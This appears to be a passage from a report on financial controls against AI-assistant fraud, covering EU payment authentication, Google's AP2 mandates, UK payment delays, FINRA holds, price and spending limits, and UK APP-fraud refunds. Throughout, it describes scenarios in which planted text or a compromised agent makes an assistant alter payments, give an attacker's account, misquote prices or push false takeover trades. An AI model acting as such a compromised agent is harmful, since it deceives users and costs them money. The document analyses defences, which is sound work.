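When customers in the European Union pay online, they often have to prove who they are in two ways, for example with a fingerprint and a registered phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018, amended in 2022 and 2023) ties that proof to a single payment. Under Article 5, the bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must work only for that amount and payee. The bank must also protect what appears on the screen from alteration.

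If a user approves a €500 payment to a plumber and a compromised agent then raises the sum to €5,000 or swaps the account number, the code no longer matches and the bank rejects the payment. The protection is weaker for a batch of payments, where the code has to match only the total and the list of payees. An agent could shift money from one approved supplier to another and the code would still match.

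The rule doesn't prescribe a technology, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's own device doesn't have to calculate the code. So whether the check is out of band depends on the bank's design and on what the agent can access. An agent with full control of the user's phone might open the banking app and approve the payment itself.

The code also doesn't catch errors made before the payment. In OWASP's invoice scenario, the copilot gives the user the attacker's account number, and the user approves a payment to that account. A name check is more useful here. The UK's Confirmation of Payee service, which Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes, compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. If the user types the supplier's name and the account belongs to someone else, the two won't match. This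 checks part of the user's reason for paying, that the account is the supplier's, against a record the copilot can't edit. The attacker could still open an account in a similar name, or have the copilot tell the user that the supplier now uses a different company to collect its bills.

### Signed mandates for agents that shop

Payment codes depend on a person being there to look at the amount. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases made by an AI agent, sometimes while its user is away. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. According to PayPal, one of Google's partners, the first version had an Intent Mandate for purchases in the user's absence, along with Cart and Payment Mandates. The two kinds in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* are a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods and goes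 to the merchant, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money and goes to the firms that handle the payment.

If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model.
3. The user reads the checkout on that screen and signs the mandates.
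4. The merchant and the payment firms check the signatures. They also check a hash, a short string calculated from the checkout, which would come out differently if anyone had changed the checkout.
5. The merchant and its payment processor issue receipts that refer to the mandates.

If the user will be away, they instead sign "open" mandates, which set conditions and name the agent's cryptographic key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs the final mandates with its key, and the merchant and payment firms check the purchase against the user's conditions.

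The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, which is why the screen must not use a language model. But two of its provisions still rely on trusting the agent or its provider. To stop an agent from making several purchases with one authorisation, AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate until someone has rejected the last one. A compromised agent may ignore that rule, so the payment firms need their own way to detect reuse. AP2 also lets firms accept a signature because the agent's provider is on a trusted list, instead of requiring the user's own credential. The proof of the user's consent then depends partly on the provider, so it offers little protection if the provider is misleading the user.

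In a dispute, an investigator can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the checkout, the payment and the receipts belong together. According to AP2, the mandates can then serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". This would help a user whose agent ordered ten tickets instead of two, or a merchant whose customer falsely denies an order, but not the participants in Li and colleagues' ride-booking task. The mandates would prove that the user agreed to QuickRide's fare, but the specification doesn't require a record of the inflated fare that the agent quoted for QuickRide's competitor.

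AP2 leaves the dispute procedure to others. In April 2026, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. That July, *AP2*, a guide by the web-software company Lumar, described adoption as "early pilots", so the protocol's effect on fraud is unknown.

### Why a convinced user confirms

A broker could borrow ideas from both the EU rule and AP2, although neither was written for share orders. Suppose the user in the takeover trade has to approve the order on a separate phone, which shows 5,000 shares at $2.00 and a total of $10,000. The user unlocks the phone with a fingerprint, reads the figures and approves. The right person has placed the order they intended, but they still lose $3,750 when the price falls.

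A second or third confirmation would add very little, because the user would answer the same question with the same false belief. To help, the confirmation screen would have to contain new information, such as a statement from the broker that neither company has announced a bid.

| Control | Right person? | Right transaction? | True reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tied to amount and payee | Yes | Yes | No |
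| Signed mandate | Yes, if the user's own credential signs it | Yes, or within the user's conditions | No |
| Delay | No | No | Gives someone time to find out |
| Independent price check | No | No | May show that something is wrong |
| Spending limit | No | No | No, but it limits the loss |

Mandates could do a little more than the table shows, because AP2 lets developers define new conditions as long as ordinary code can check them. A user who wanted an agent to trade on takeovers could sign a mandate to buy only after the company has published the bid through its official channel. The broker would then check the reason for the trade as well as the price. This works only for reasons a program can look up, and the user has to set the condition before an exciting story appears.

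### Delaying a payment or a trade

In the takeover story, an announcement was due within the hour, so even a one-day wait would have exposed it as false. Since 30 October 2024, UK payment firms have been allowed to delay a bank transfer by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that a firm must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day and delay the payment no longer than necessary.

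The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) adds that the suspicion needs an objective factual basis. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions, but isn't enough by itself to justify a delay. This protects legitimate customers and also makes the power to delay harder to use against a manipulated assistant, because the bank doesn't see the assistant's advice. If the bank asks about the payment and the customer says their assistant found the invoice in their inbox, that answer gives the bank no reason for suspicion.

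Banks and other firms told the FCA that some payers come to trust the fraudster, and that a payer whose bank refuses a payment may send it through another bank. The firms wanted to use the delay to talk such people out of paying, and the FCA confirmed that the rules don't prevent this. Someone who trusts their AI assistant might also try another bank after a refusal, perhaps on the assistant's advice.

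The UK power covers payments, so it could delay a transfer to a broker but not a trade ordered by a user whose money is already with the broker. In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, has a rule that covers trades. The rule, *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, took effect in 2018 for money and securities leaving an account, and an amendment adopted in 2022 extended it to securities transactions. It applies to customers aged 65 and over, and to younger adults whose broker reasonably believes an impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

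A broker may hold an order from one of these customers if it reasonably believes that somebody is exploiting the customer financially, which includes gaining control of their money by deception. The broker must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days it must notify everyone authorised to use the account and the customer's trusted contact, a person the customer has named for such situations, unless it suspects them of taking part. The hold can last 15 business days, plus 10 if the review supports the suspicion and another 30 if the broker has reported the case to a regulator or court. Using the rule is optional, and a broker that follows it does not break certain other FINRA rules by holding the order.

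Rule 2165 probably wouldn't cover most users in the takeover trade, because they would be too young and healthy. In January 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) proposed a new Rule 2166, which would allow a "speed bump" of up to five business days for any customer if the broker reasonably believes a fraudster is targeting them. In August, FINRA asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve a version with a limit of ten business days, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). The same filing would raise the limit under Rule 2165 from 55 to 145 business days.

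The evidence that holds reduce losses is thin. A 2020 FINRA review called its protections for older investors "helpful and effective", but it relied on feedback and didn't measure how much money the protections saved. FINRA's survey of brokers that year shows why it wants longer holds. About 53% had been unable to resolve at least one case within 25 business days, and most of those brokers said their slower cases took 51 to 100 days on average. Such cases may need a social worker or the police, whereas a broker can check whether a company has announced a takeover in a few minutes.

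### What a delay costs

FINRA expects some customers to miss investment opportunities, resent the interference or move their money elsewhere, but says it can't estimate how much this would cost. UK payment firms have to cover interest and charges that a delay causes, such as a late-payment fee, but the customer bears the loss of any profit on an investment they couldn't make in time.

Holding an order like the one in the takeover trade could cost the customer the whole $5,000 gain from a real bid. Buying was worthwhile if the story was more than about 43% likely to be true, so holding such orders helps customers on average only if more than about 57% of the stories are false. One suspicious feature will seldom justify that much confidence that a story is false, but a sudden price rise, a cluster of orders and the lack of any announcement might together.

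Most wrongly delayed orders would cost the customer far less than $5,000, because an ordinary share is about as likely to fall as to rise during the delay. Suppose a broker handles 100,000 orders, including the 20 from the takeover trade, and its software catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The broker would delay about 100 legitimate orders to save $67,500, which is worthwhile if the delay costs those customers less than about $675 each on average.

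Delaying a sale can be worse than delaying a purchase. A user who has realised that the takeover story is false needs to sell quickly, and a broker that froze all trading in the share would stop that user from selling while the price fell. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, also objected in a letter to FINRA that investors who had done nothing wrong could face "months-long freezes" (quoted in InvestmentNews). A hold that ends as soon as the broker has checked the companies' announcements would largely avoid both problems.

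### Price checks and spending limits

A price check compares the order with a record the assistant didn't supply. The result depends on which earlier price the broker chooses. At $2.00, the share costs 60% more than its usual $1.25, but if it has traded at $2.00 for the last ten minutes, comparing it with recent trades would reveal nothing unusual. Price bands, which block trades too far from a reference price, apply a similar check across the market. The SEC approved temporary bands for overnight trading in August 2026. Bands that move with recent prices can stop a sudden jump, but an attacker could still raise the price in smaller steps.

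A broker could also let customers set a price limit in advance, such as requiring a day's wait for any purchase more than 20% above the previous day's closing price. In the takeover trade, the users could then pay at most $1.50 without waiting.

Loss per user = 5,000 × ($1.50 − $1.25) = $1,250

Attacker's gain = 100,000 × ($1.50 − $1.25) = $25,000

The attacker's gain falls by two-thirds even if nobody recognises that the story is false. The ceiling would also block purchases after a genuine bid, since real takeovers cause sudden price rises too. A long-term investor would hardly notice the ceiling, but someone who trades on news would probably switch it off.

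Spending limits are simpler still. If each user could put only $2,000 a day into a share they had never owned, the most they could lose at these prices would be $750. The attacker would need 100 buyers instead of 20 to sell the whole holding. At the same rate of success, the false story would have to reach 1,000 users, which would make the cluster of orders easier to spot. Customers will sometimes have good reason to exceed the limit, so they need a way to raise it. The broker should make that process slow and keep the assistant out of it, because otherwise the assistant will explain how to raise the limit in the same message that recommends the share.

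### Reimbursing victims in the UK

Since October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required payment firms to refund eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. In APP fraud, a fraudster deceives a person into sending money to an account outside that person's control, where the recipient or the purpose isn't what the payer intended. The victim's firm pays the refund, and the firm that received the money owes it half. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and eligible charities. The PSR's *APP scams reimbursement consolidated policy statement* (2025) explains that they apply to Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers, and that substantially the same rules apply to CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments.

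A firm may deduct up to £100 from each claim, and may reject a claim if the customer ignored warnings or otherwise took too little care. Reimbursement is capped at £85,000 per claim, which the PSR's *APP scams maximum level of reimbursement policy statement* (2024) reduced from the £415,000 set the previous December. The regulator calculated in *APP scams max claim limit CBA* (2024) that the lower cap would still cover more than 99% of claims and about 90% of losses.

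Frontier Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the scheme for the PSR, compared its first year with 2023.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments over Faster Payments per month | About 40,000 | About 35,000 |
| Share of losses that firms refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Scams through international payments, per year | £21 million | £60 million |
| Scams through crypto exchanges, per year | £59 million | £153 million |

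The last two rows compare 2023 with 2025 and cover payments outside the scheme. The value of scams over Faster Payments fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, while firms' other costs rose by £44–56 million. Firms paid out about as much in refunds as before, because there was less fraud to refund. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) gives a higher refund rate, 88% or £316 million since the scheme began, but that figure excludes losses the scheme doesn't cover.

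The scheme applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group, so it is uncertain how much of the fall it caused. Frontier Economics notes that the firms with the most fraud improved the most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%. This fits the theory that firms act when fraud costs them money, and the firms said the same in interviews. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway, which weakens this evidence.

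Some of the fraud probably moved to payments that the scheme doesn't cover. The increases in international and crypto scams together exceed the £73 million fall. But crypto scams were already growing before the scheme began, and the Faster Payments figures include many of them, so the increases can't simply be subtracted from the fall. Frontier Economics concludes that consumers are still better off overall. Its data are of little use for judging investment fraud, which victims may take 18 months on average to report.

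### Who should bear the loss

The main argument for making firms pay is that they can do more than their customers to prevent fraud. A customer may have only one persuasive message to judge, but a bank sees thousands of payments and can close a fraudster's account. The UK results support this argument, especially for receiving firms, which had little financial reason to look for fraudsters among their own customers until they owed half of each refund.

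So far there is little sign that expecting a refund makes people careless or leads them to invent claims, which is the usual objection to refunds. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had taken too little care, and 0.5% because the customer was the fraudster. But only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme in January 2025, so it could not yet have made most people less careful. Carelessness and false claims may become more common as more people learn about it.

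It is already much stronger for trades. If a refund covered everything except the first $100 of the loss in the takeover trade, a user who gave the story a probability p of being true would find buying worthwhile when

p × $5,000 > (1 − p) × $100,

which requires a probability of only 2% instead of 43%. Customers could gamble on every rumour, keep the profits and claim that their assistant had misled them whenever they lost. A person who sends money to a false supplier has no such chance of a profit.

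The UK scheme avoids this problem because the takeover trade almost certainly falls outside it. The user's money went to a real broker and bought shares, both as the user intended. The financial controllers who received the false $88,000 invoices would probably get no refund either, since their companies are likely to be too large. A private person or a very small business that paid a false supplier on an assistant's advice might well qualify. The outcome could depend on their bank, because one firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for lack of care while others rejected none for that reason.

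The company that runs the assistant isn't part of the 50:50 split, although it may be in the best position to keep planted text away from the model. AP2's documentation raises the question of whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or a payment firm should be accountable for a bad purchase, and offers evidence to help payment networks decide. Adding the assistant's provider to the split would give it the incentive that receiving banks now have, but would also lead to more disputes between firms. Grant Thornton's *APP fraud reimbursement scheme impact on payments firms* criticises the scheme for already lacking a formal way to settle disputes between the two firms over refunds.

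For trades, a narrower duty would make more sense than a general refund. A broker could owe compensation if it skipped an easy check, such as looking for an official announcement before accepting a rush of orders in an obscure share. An assistant's provider could owe compensation if planted text had changed the advice. Proving that would require a record of what the assistant read. The provider holds that record and would have good reason to delete it unless the law required it to be kept.
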